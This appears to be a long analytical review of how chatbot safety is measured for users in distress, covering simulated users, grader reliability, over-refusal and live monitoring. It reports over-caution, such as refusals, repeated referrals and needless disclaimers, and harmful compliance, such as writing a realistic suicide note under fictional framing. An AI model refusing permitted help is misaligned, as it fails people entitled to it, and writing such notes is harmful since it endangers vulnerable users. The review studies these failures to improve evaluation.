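Mock and colleagues used clinicians' ratings to choose the model that would play the teenagers in SAFE-Teen. Four clinicians read ten conversations, half with GPT-5.6 Terra as the teenager and half with GPT-5.4 Mini, without knowing which was which. They rated Terra very realistic in seven of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other five. They rated Mini very realistic in four, mostly realistic in seven and "mixed" in one. The researchers chose Terra and had another model check whether each simulated teenager was as open or evasive as the scenario required. If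 not, the simulator could try again up to three times.

These results are good, but the check was very small. It also had no teenage reviewers. Clinicians mainly know how teenagers talk to clinicians, and a 15-year-old may write quite differently to a chatbot at night.

Another approach is to compare simulated messages with real ones. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare the language of its simulated patients with transcripts of 50 real conversations with a voice chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the transcripts had excluded people at risk, so the comparison included only simulated patients who weren't at risk. It therefore doesn't show that the simulated suicidal patients sound like real suicidal people.

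### High agreement on easy questions

K-Bench covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and its grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If two graders each approved 97% of replies at random, they would also agree about 94% of the time.

K-Bench's grader did better than that on some questions, but nearly 60% of the items came from parts of the test where it agreed with clinicians at least 99% of the time. Most models score close to full marks on those parts, so a grader that approved everything might do almost as well there. The grader agreed with clinicians 87% of the time on how thoroughly the chatbot explored a risk, which is where models differ most. It agreed with them 77.5% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was, though pairs of clinicians agreed with each other only 65.7% of the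 time.

In *MHSafeEval*, a test of harmful behaviour by AI counsellors, the grader agreed with two experts and their consensus on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* (2026) describes this as strong alignment, although a common scale rates such kappa values as fair. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so researchers should publish both figures, along with the share of replies that the grader and the experts each approved.

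An easy validation set can have the same effect. In the first version of *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, the SIM-VAIL study, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their grader on conversations they had selected as clearly high or low in risk. The grader separated the two groups almost perfectly, which shows that it can recognise extremes, but most of the difficult cases fall in between. The psychiatrist who reviewed its scores was also one of the researchers.

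### Vague criteria and overall impressions

A vague criterion such as "supportive" causes problems for both the grader and the clinicians who check it. Using a single score for several qualities makes this worse. A warm reply that omits a crisis line might get the same 3 out of 5 as a cold reply that includes one, so a developer couldn't tell which fault to fix.

Giving each quality its own scale doesn't always get raters to judge them separately. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study scored the severity of possible harm separately from its likelihood, but the two scores rose and fell almost together. The psychiatrists seem to have based both scores on one overall impression of danger.

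Mock and colleagues tried four ways of prompting their grader and chose to have it score one criterion at a time, which gave more verdicts with a clear majority. Their clinicians still found it hard to separate a partial failure from a complete one, and disagreed about how much a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager hadn't raised.

### Models that grade their relatives

A model used as a grader might favour replies written by itself or by another model from the same company, perhaps because the models share a style or miss the same problems. In HealthBench's early results, for instance, GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models tested.

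In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely when it graded its own conversations, with an alpha of 0.92, compared with 0.71 when it graded Gemini's. This is probably because its conversations were easier to judge, rather than because it had special insight into its own replies. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, and the other graders showed a similar pattern.

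Bentley and colleagues nevertheless advise against using only the model being tested, or one from the same family, as the grader, and suggest combining several graders. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations drawn from HealthBench, uses a panel of three graders from different companies. This makes it less likely that one grader's bias towards related models will decide the result, but it doesn't help if all the graders are too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders approved more replies than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), so it isn't clear which of them the graders should have matched.

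### Developer interfaces and consumer apps

Even a perfect grader would give a misleading result if it judged replies that ordinary users never see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 14 scenarios involving psychosis, mania, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, both through the developer interface and in the ChatGPT app. In the app, research assistants pasted in each of the simulated user's messages by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply.

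GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did worse in the app, but by a smaller margin. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. A researcher who used only the developer interface would therefore have seen a much larger improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 than ChatGPT's users got. The developer interface also changed over time, and the same model name gave the opposite results two months later.

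The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 scenarios and the graders weren't clinicians. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also found differences in a larger study of general abilities, bias and sycophancy, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chatbot apps and the developer interfaces. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and changing its settings or adding a system prompt didn't reliably close the gap. Which interface scored higher varied between tests, so researchers can't estimate how the app would do by subtracting a few points.

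K-Bench's conversations are all in English, which also limits the conclusions. People elsewhere may use different slang for suicide and need different crisis lines, and a grader that agrees with English-speaking clinicians may miss a coded phrase in Korean. HealthBench covers 49 languages, so broader tests are feasible, but researchers would need clinicians to check the grader in each language.

### Anthropic's checklist applied to SAFE-Teen

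In August 2026 Anthropic launched a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users' well-being. Its guidance for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists the qualities of a good test and many of the faults described above. SAFE-Teen, published that November, is one of the more careful tests but meets only some of the recommendations.

| Anthropic's recommendation | Does SAFE-Teen meet it? |
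|---|---|
| Define what counts as a pass or failure | Yes, with 22 written criteria |
| Score separate qualities separately | Yes, one criterion at a time |
| Use realistic conversations with several turns | Yes, up to 20 exchanges |
| Involve clinical experts | Yes, 12 clinicians helped design it |
| Include at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations | Yes, 106 scenarios |
| Be open about the limits of simulation | Yes, including the lack of review by teenagers |
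| Let others reproduce the results | Partly: the rubric and prompts are public, but the full scenarios are not |
| Measure over-refusal as well as harm | No, none of the criteria penalises refusing a harmless request |
| Test the product that the claims are about | No, it uses developer interfaces, with settings meant to resemble free products for some models |
| Check the grader against experts and report agreement | Yes, but on few relevant cases |
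| Use a different model as grader from those under test | No, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is both |
| Cover different regions and languages | No, the clinicians are all based in the US, and the researchers leave multilingual tests to future work |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both a grader and one of the models tested. This doesn't seem to have put it in first place, since GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the teen prompt. The results would still be more convincing with a grader from a company that had no model in the test.

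The evidence for the grader, Sonnet 5.5, is limited. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 91% of 612 items. Most of those items concerned criteria that didn't apply, such as the eating disorder rule in a conversation about an abusive aunt. The clinicians and the grader both rated a reply in only 58 cases, an average of fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria, and alpha for those cases was 0.66. The researchers also used these conversations to choose Sonnet over GPT-6.1 Sol, so its agreement may be slightly lower on new ones.

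Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the large differences that SAFE-Teen found, such as the fall in failures on emotional dependence with the teen prompt. The failure rate it reports on indirect signs of suicide risk is less certain, because it depends on a difficult judgement that clinicians have checked in very few conversations. Clinician ratings of another hundred replies to teenagers who hint at suicide would reduce that uncertainty more than thousands of extra simulations.

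## Measuring over-caution and its cost to users

Neither SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria nor OpenAI's safe completion rate penalises a chatbot for refusing a harmless request. If a test counts only broken rules, a model can therefore score better by helping less.

Suppose a man writes that his brother died by suicide in the spring, and asks why someone who seemed fine would do that. He isn't in danger and wants to understand what happened. An over-cautious chatbot could fail him in several ways:

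- It says it can't discuss suicide.
- It gives him a crisis line number and nothing else.
- It tells him repeatedly that it isn't a therapist and that he should see one.
- It talks warmly about his brother until the word "suicide" comes up, then switches to the tone of a public notice.

None of these replies contains anything dangerous, so a grader that checks only for disallowed content might pass them all. A helpful answer would explain how people hide their distress and why relatives so often miss it, but it would also be longer, which gives the model more chances to break a rule. In training, the *h* × *s* reward discourages useless replies by giving them a low score however safe they are, while a test that reports only safety doesn't penalize them.

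### What over-caution may cost

The bereaved man can probably ask someone else, but a person who can't might take the same reply as a rejection, stop mentioning the subject and become more isolated. This is plausible but still conjecture. The experiments on chatbots and loneliness compared warm chatbots with cold ones, or chatbots with people and other activities, and didn't test how a refusal or a lecture affects someone in crisis.

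There is better evidence about the limits of referrals. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on people at risk. When people search online about suicide and see a crisis line number, only a minority call it. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards it but, on average, have not made people more likely to seek it. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern researchers call help negation.

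A phone number alone will therefore often fail to get people help, particularly those who need it most. This doesn't mean that giving the number does harm, and leaving it out could be much worse. Nepal and colleagues also cite a survey in which people's intention to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts had little connection with their intention to tell another person. So developers can't assume that someone a chatbot turns away will talk to a person instead.

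### Counting refusals

The simplest way to measure over-caution is to send a model harmless questions on a sensitive subject and count how many it refuses. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, or about one in 1,300. The table gives Anthropic's figures from September 2026, with margins of error in brackets.

| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
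|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.15% (±0.08) | 0.45% (±0.23) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% (±0.09) | 0.45% (±0.34) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.43% (±0.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.45% (±0.34) |

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 without a system prompt, so its score is best compared with the first column, though only loosely because the test has changed. Outright refusals are rare in both columns. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 also rarely refused benign requests across its safety tests.

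With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 94% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 60% without it. The drawback, shown in the second column, is that it refused about one in 220 benign questions, up from none. That looks like a very good tradeoff if refusals are the main drawback.

A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, calls refusals of benign requests "the real test" now that models score almost perfectly on harmful ones. Across all sensitive subjects, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, mostly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. It refused benign questions about suicide only a third as often.

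But these rates miss most of the ways a chatbot could fail the bereaved man. Anthropic counts an over-refusal only when the model declines to engage, so the rates exclude answers that are hard to find among disclaimers. They also exclude fiction, which Anthropic classes as ambiguous.

A low refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model handles real conversations well. Claude Opus 4.1 refused none of the benign requests, yet it behaved appropriately in only 56% of Anthropic's longer scenarios. That score doesn't distinguish replies that were too cautious from replies that weren't cautious enough. Separate scores for unnecessary referrals, repeated disclaimers and unanswered questions would be more useful.

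### Does GPT-6 Astra's improvement extend to distress?

The GPT-6 Astra card charts safety against helpfulness. On this chart, a model that only becomes more cautious will do better on harmful requests and worse on legitimate ones. A Pareto improvement, by contrast, makes at least one measure better and none worse.

OpenAI reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and that it is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or needlessly judgemental caveats. This measure of over-caution is broader than Anthropic's because it includes such caveats.

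OpenAI presents the chart as a general result and doesn't claim a separate improvement for distress. An average across subjects can hide a decline in one of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 legitimate requests, of which 50 concern grief, past self-harm or a suicidal friend:

| Requests | Old model helps | New model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Other subjects (950) | 855 (90%) | 912 (96%) |
| Distress (50) | 45 (90%) | 38 (76%) |
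| All (1,000) | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) |

If the new model were also safer, the chart would show a Pareto improvement, even though the model had become much less helpful to people asking about distress.

These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Astra follows this pattern. Astra did improve on conversations in which signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually, but that test measures whether the model notices the danger and responds safely, not whether it is helpful.

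One point per model also hides differences between users. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company flags as potentially high-risk. OpenAI describes this as protection against dual-use risks, not as a measure for people in distress, but it shows how a model could be helpful on average and still over-cautious with particular users.

OpenAI could answer the question by plotting the same chart for distress alone. MentalHealthBench might supply part of the material.

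### What chatbots do when users decline help

Nepal and colleagues' audit tested the point at which a referral may become over-caution: when the user has already said no. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation went through three stages:

1. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Clinicians adapted the wording from the Columbia scale.
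2. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. The refusals included "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" and "No one has or will understand me". This stage ended as soon as a reply contained no referral.
3. The user changed the subject and talked about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending help, from 0 to 10. They counted even a passing mention of a crisis line or a trusted friend.

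The chatbots referred the user to outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly always named a specific service. Their later replies differed greatly, with mean persistence ranging from 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 9.33 and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 8.17. The table lists all 17 chatbots from most to least persistent. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last is the share of replies after a refusal.

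| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 82% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 97% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 55% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13% | 66% | 95% |
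| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 5% | 50% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 8% | 88% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 8% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 37% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 35% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% |

The seriousness of the disclosure made a fairly small difference to persistence, but a large one to whether the chatbot raised the matter again later:

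| What the user disclosed | Mean persistence | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be dead | 3.0 refusals | 40% |
| Active thoughts of suicide | 3.3 refusals | 53% |
| Intention to act | 4.3 refusals | 68% |

Which chatbot the person was using mattered much more than how much danger they were in.

### Care or nagging?

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, and its replies sound a lot like nagging. It kept recommending help through almost every refusal, but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies and offered to continue the conversation in fewer than 1%. Its roughly 1,500 replies at this stage gave much the same advice, though no two were identical.

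A model can keep recommending help after a user refuses it and still give attentive replies. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help after most refusals, but 97% of its replies included a question about safety, 95% included an offer to keep talking, and 97% included advice to put any means of suicide out of reach.

Despite its score of 0.01, Claude Opus 5.5 did not give up. It asked about safety in every reply after a refusal, and in 76% of conversations it raised outside help again after the user had changed the subject. That may be close to what a tactful friend would do. But waiting for a better moment is risky when someone has said they intend to die today, and some of those users might close the chat first.

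In suicide-prevention courses such as QPR, much of persuading someone to accept help consists of finding out what is stopping them. Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was getting in the way. The question would suit a message such as "No one has or will understand me". The person may once have called a helpline and felt judged, or may be afraid that someone will send the police, and each calls for a different response.

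The case for asking rests on how people persuade each other, and Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested which chatbot approach best encourages people to seek help. Asking can also go wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The chatbot needs to accept that a user's last call to a crisis service went badly without suggesting that the next one will too.

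Ceasing to recommend help early also carries a risk, because the chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It did ask about the user's safety, but someone who wants to avoid other people could take the reply as agreement. The strength of the correlation is uncertain because the graders disagreed about which replies presented the chatbot this way. In a sample of 200 replies, the study's main grader found this framing in 35%, while three other models found it in 15% to 28%.

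The newer version was less persistent in all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions. In the two OpenAI lines, mean persistence fell by about half. Nepal and colleagues treat this as a warning that newer models aren't necessarily safer, but on a test of nagging the same change would be an improvement. The drop may be a side effect of training models to lecture less, but the cause can't be determined from the audit.

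The audit also can't show what users of the finished products would see, because the researchers used developer interfaces without system prompts and the simulated user never softened or explained a refusal. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the Claude app with accounts representing teenagers. It reports in *Claude* that the chatbot kept directing testers towards real-world help even when they pushed back. Common Sense Media tested older models, and the app adds its own instructions, so the two results don't contradict each other.

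Counting referrals is a poor way to measure either care or nagging. A better test would vary the user's reason for declining a referral and check whether the chatbot's next reply addresses that reason.

### Stories about suicide

A chatbot can easily make either mistake with creative writing, because a novelist and a suicidal person can ask for a character's suicide note in exactly the same words. The chatbot may lecture the novelist or give the suicidal person a note they can use.

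Chatbots sometimes comply with harmful requests. When a Common Sense Media tester asked Claude for a suicide note for a fictional story, it wrote a realistic one. Transluce found similar failures in other recent models. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 5 was somewhat susceptible to fictional and role-play framings, though that finding wasn't specific to suicide.

There is much less evidence about how often chatbots wrongly refuse writers' requests. Anthropic's published refusal rates don't measure this because they cover only benign requests, so a model that refused every novelist could still have a refusal rate of zero.

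How much caution is reasonable depends on what the chatbot withholds. If one in 200 requests for a fictional suicide note came from someone in danger, declining them all would inconvenience 199 writers for each person it might protect. That is probably worth it for a complete, realistic note, because the writer loses one passage they can write themselves, and the note is the part of the story that someone could most easily use in real life. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would be much worse for writers. The chatbot could no longer help them portray the character's isolation, a friend who almost asks what is wrong, or the family's year after the death, and the refusal would do little more to protect the person in danger.

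A chatbot can therefore help with nearly all of the novel. It might offer to write the scene in which the sister finds the note, showing her reaction but not the note's text. Some writers will find this prudish, and there are good literary reasons to include such notes. But the chatbot can say plainly what it is leaving out and write the scene without a warning in every paragraph.

Safeguards outside the chatbot's reply can also reduce the conflict. Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide, and a banner then directs the user to human support. A novelist can ignore the banner, and the reply doesn't need to repeat the helpline number.

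Researchers could measure over-caution and missed danger together by sending the same creative request in two conversations. In one, the earlier messages would be about plot and character, and in the other, the user would have mentioned giving away their belongings. A good model would help freely in the first conversation and respond to the danger in the second. A model that gave the same reply in both would fail at least one, whether it refused or complied.

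### Complaints about switching models

Over-caution can also come from the product around the model. In September 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the app was switching their sensitive chats away from the model they had chosen. Someone unaware of this might think they had said something wrong. It is unknown whether this makes people less willing to confide, and the complaints came from people strongly attached to GPT-4o. The switch may also have protected some of them, since GPT-4o handled delusions much worse than GPT-5 when researchers tested both in the app.

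To judge the harm to users, outsiders would need to know how often the system switches people who are in no danger to another model. Anthropic has published a related figure for other subjects. When a user's question to Fable 5 triggers its safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. The company doesn't say what share of the switches are mistakes. A switch may also bother someone asking about computer security less than someone talking about a child's death.

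Telling users when a different model takes over might help. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, criticises Anthropic's launch partly because the company told users about some of the new safety measures but not about others that modified the model. In a chat about suicide, a short message explaining the switch and saying that the user has done nothing wrong would be kinder than an unexplained change of tone. It could also interrupt the conversation at a bad moment, so a developer would have to test it.

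### Following the policy and helping the person

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's safety report on that model for a related reason. The report's measures for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm record only whether the model violated the policy. Mowshowitz cares more about "whether the response helps versus harms the user". By that standard, a polite reply that doesn't help the bereaved man shouldn't count as a success.

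A policy can include much of what makes a response helpful. Mental health experts helped OpenAI shape the behaviour it wants, and its Model Spec classes a disclaimer followed by a helpline number as a violation. If the grader applies that standard, a score for compliance with the policy penalises some unhelpful replies. Graders can also check a written rule more consistently than they can guess whether a user felt better.

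This is a good argument for keeping compliance scores, but it doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, because a reply can avoid everything the policy forbids and still fall well short of what the experts would have written. OpenAI seems to accept the need for a second measure, since it has added MentalHealthBench and the chart of safety against helpfulness. Both still measure the reply, not what happens to the person afterwards.

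Common Sense Media found that Claude couldn't reliably balance giving information, listening supportively and referring users to real-world help. It judged Claude's replies on sensitive subjects to be sometimes too direct and sometimes too generic. When one tester said they couldn't find joy in anything, Claude acknowledged the feeling and asked about self-harm and whether they had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. When another asked how to hide scars, Claude gave detailed advice before asking whether the scars came from self-harm.

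Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, and it judges Claude's replies accordingly. It criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in sensitive conversations instead of quickly directing users to real-world care. It also praises Claude for saying it would not keep engaging with a tester who had symptoms of serious psychosis and refused help. That reply would violate the Model Spec's rule against quitting a conversation.

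## Detecting risk and measuring failures in live use

Tests before release use conversations that researchers chose or invented. To learn how often a chatbot fails real users, a company has to search an enormous number of ordinary messages for the few that come from people in danger. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team originally looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

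### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of each of the company's three categories of distress. It doesn't appear to have published newer estimates. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) puts ChatGPT's claimed audience at over 1 billion weekly users as of September 2026, so the last column applies the old rates to 1 billion people. The results are only illustrative because the rates may have changed.

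| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the last column would count them more than once. In the first row, the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users leaves out.

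The estimates describe what people write, which can differ from their mental state. They leave out anyone who is suicidal but never mentions it to ChatGPT, and they may include people who wrote something alarming without meaning it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, with OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, the results would be:

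| Users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not showing signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but users without signs are so numerous that the 1% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the users with signs.

OpenAI describes this as a tradeoff between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system detects). A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. The detector in this example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%, without missing more people, for half its flags to be correct.

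Published accuracy figures can understate the share of flags that will be false alarms in live use, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of dangerous cases than real traffic does. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) presents a filter that caught 96.7% of the suicide cases in its test and correctly cleared 97.8% of the others. About 14% of the test cases involved suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's suicide flags were correct. If only 0.15% of cases involved suicide and the filter caught and cleared cases at the same rates, about 6% of its suicide flags would be correct.

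Checking the flagged users with a second detector would remove many of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first, about 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two detectors together would catch only 81% of the people at risk. These figures assume that the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. In practice, the same song lyrics or scene from a novel would probably cause false flags from both.

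People could do the second check instead, but there aren't enough reviewers. The detector in the example would raise more than 11 million flags a week with 1 billion weekly users. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 24,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages as a tiny group that can't keep up.

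False alarms also make it hard to estimate how many people are in distress. A company can start from the share of users its detector flags and correct for the detector's known errors. In the example, the detector would flag 1.13% of users. If the company believed the false alarm rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate that 0.26% of users showed signs of suicidal planning. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, it would estimate 0.04%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but it gave no margins of error.

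### How much traffic a fair comparison needs

Suppose one message in 100,000 gets an undesired reply, and a company wants to know whether a new model has cut that rate by 20%. If it has, and each model answers a million messages, the old model would give about ten undesired replies and the new one about eight, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

The number of messages needed for each model is roughly:

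*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' rates of undesired replies. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20% fall, from 0.00001 to 0.000008, takes 35 million messages per model. Detecting a 20% rise takes 43 million, so 40 million is a reasonable round figure. At that sample size, a 20% fall would mean about 320 undesired replies instead of 400.

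Larger changes are much easier to detect. A 65% fall would take only about 2.5 million messages per model.

These figures assume that a grader identifies every undesired reply and never flags a good one. If it wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000, false alarms would outnumber real failures ten to one, and detecting the 20% fall would take more than 400 million messages per model. Failures also cluster in particular conversations, which further raises the number of messages needed.

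A company can reduce the work by grading only sensitive messages. If these make up 0.05% of traffic and account for all the undesired replies, 2% of them get such a reply, and grading about 17,000 per model would be enough. But to find that many, the company would still need about 35 million messages of ordinary traffic per model.

### The falls OpenAI reported

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of the standards in its taxonomies by 65% for psychosis, mania and related symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The estimates come from live traffic and use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. Changes of this size should be detectable even though failures are rare.

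The reductions for psychosis and reliance are larger than the clinicians found when they compared the new model with GPT-4o, but smaller than the gains on the automated tests. This makes a real improvement more believable, but OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates before and after the update. If 10% of 1.5 million suicidal users received a bad reply each week before the update, a 65% fall would still leave 52,500 receiving one, compared with 5,250 if the rate started at 1%.

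OpenAI attributes the self-harm figure to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so it can't be credited to training alone. The measurements also rely on the taxonomies OpenAI used in training, so any mistakes in those taxonomies affect the measurements too.

### When tests and live use disagree

Before releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving some users the new model while others kept the old one. It compared the early results with those from its offline tests, which use difficult prepared conversations. The table shows how each GPT-5.1 model performed against its predecessor.

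| Model and area | Offline test | Live use | Confidence in the live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Worse | Worse | Low |
| Instant, self-harm | Slightly better | No change | Low |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better | High |
| Thinking, self-harm | Same or slightly worse | Better | Low |

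The clearest conflict is over GPT-5.1 Thinking and emotional reliance, because that is the only live result with high statistical confidence.

Both results may be right. Most real conversations are shorter than those in the offline tests and don't begin with a history of bad replies. A model could therefore become better at avoiding bad replies but slightly worse at recovering from them. A small drop in an offline score can also be due to chance.

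The results diverged again in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on self-harm and emotional reliance in tests with simulated users. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies in any of the three areas. It said it would investigate the disparities.

OpenAI didn't report the size of the live experiment, so it's unclear how reassuring the result is. If undesired replies occur once in 100,000 messages and each model answered 5 million, the experiment would probably miss an increase smaller than about 43%. Even when live use shows no change, a company still needs to take worse results on its hard tests seriously, particularly for suicide, where a few failures can be fatal.

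### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can also combine the two approaches by testing a new model on real conversations that aren't selected for difficulty. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model, remove information that identifies users, and have the new model write the next reply. They then estimate how often undesired behaviour would occur after release.

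OpenAI used this method to analyse about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether a behaviour's rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

This method is a promising way to catch a general decline before it reaches users, but it is less useful for rare failures with people in distress. If one reply in 100,000 is undesired, 1.3 million replayed conversations would contain only about 13 such replies. The method also replaces only the next reply, so it can't show whether the conversation would have gone better for the user over the following hour with a new model.

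Outside researchers usually can't repeat such studies. As OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the lab that built the model.

### Warning signs spread over separate chats

A model with access only to the current chat might miss signs of suicide risk from an earlier one. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that their family would be better off without them, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask for help writing a farewell message to everyone they know. Without the first chat, the model might respond as if the user were changing jobs.

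OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, are meant to connect the two. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not as a general memory of the user. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long.

The company reported these improvements in safe replies on difficult internal tests:

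| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Warning signs across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after. If "improved by 50%" means a relative change, a model that replied safely in 40% of cases would reach 60%. If it means percentage points, the same model would reach 90%.

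OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contain a trivial error, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong, which would be much worse for the people concerned.

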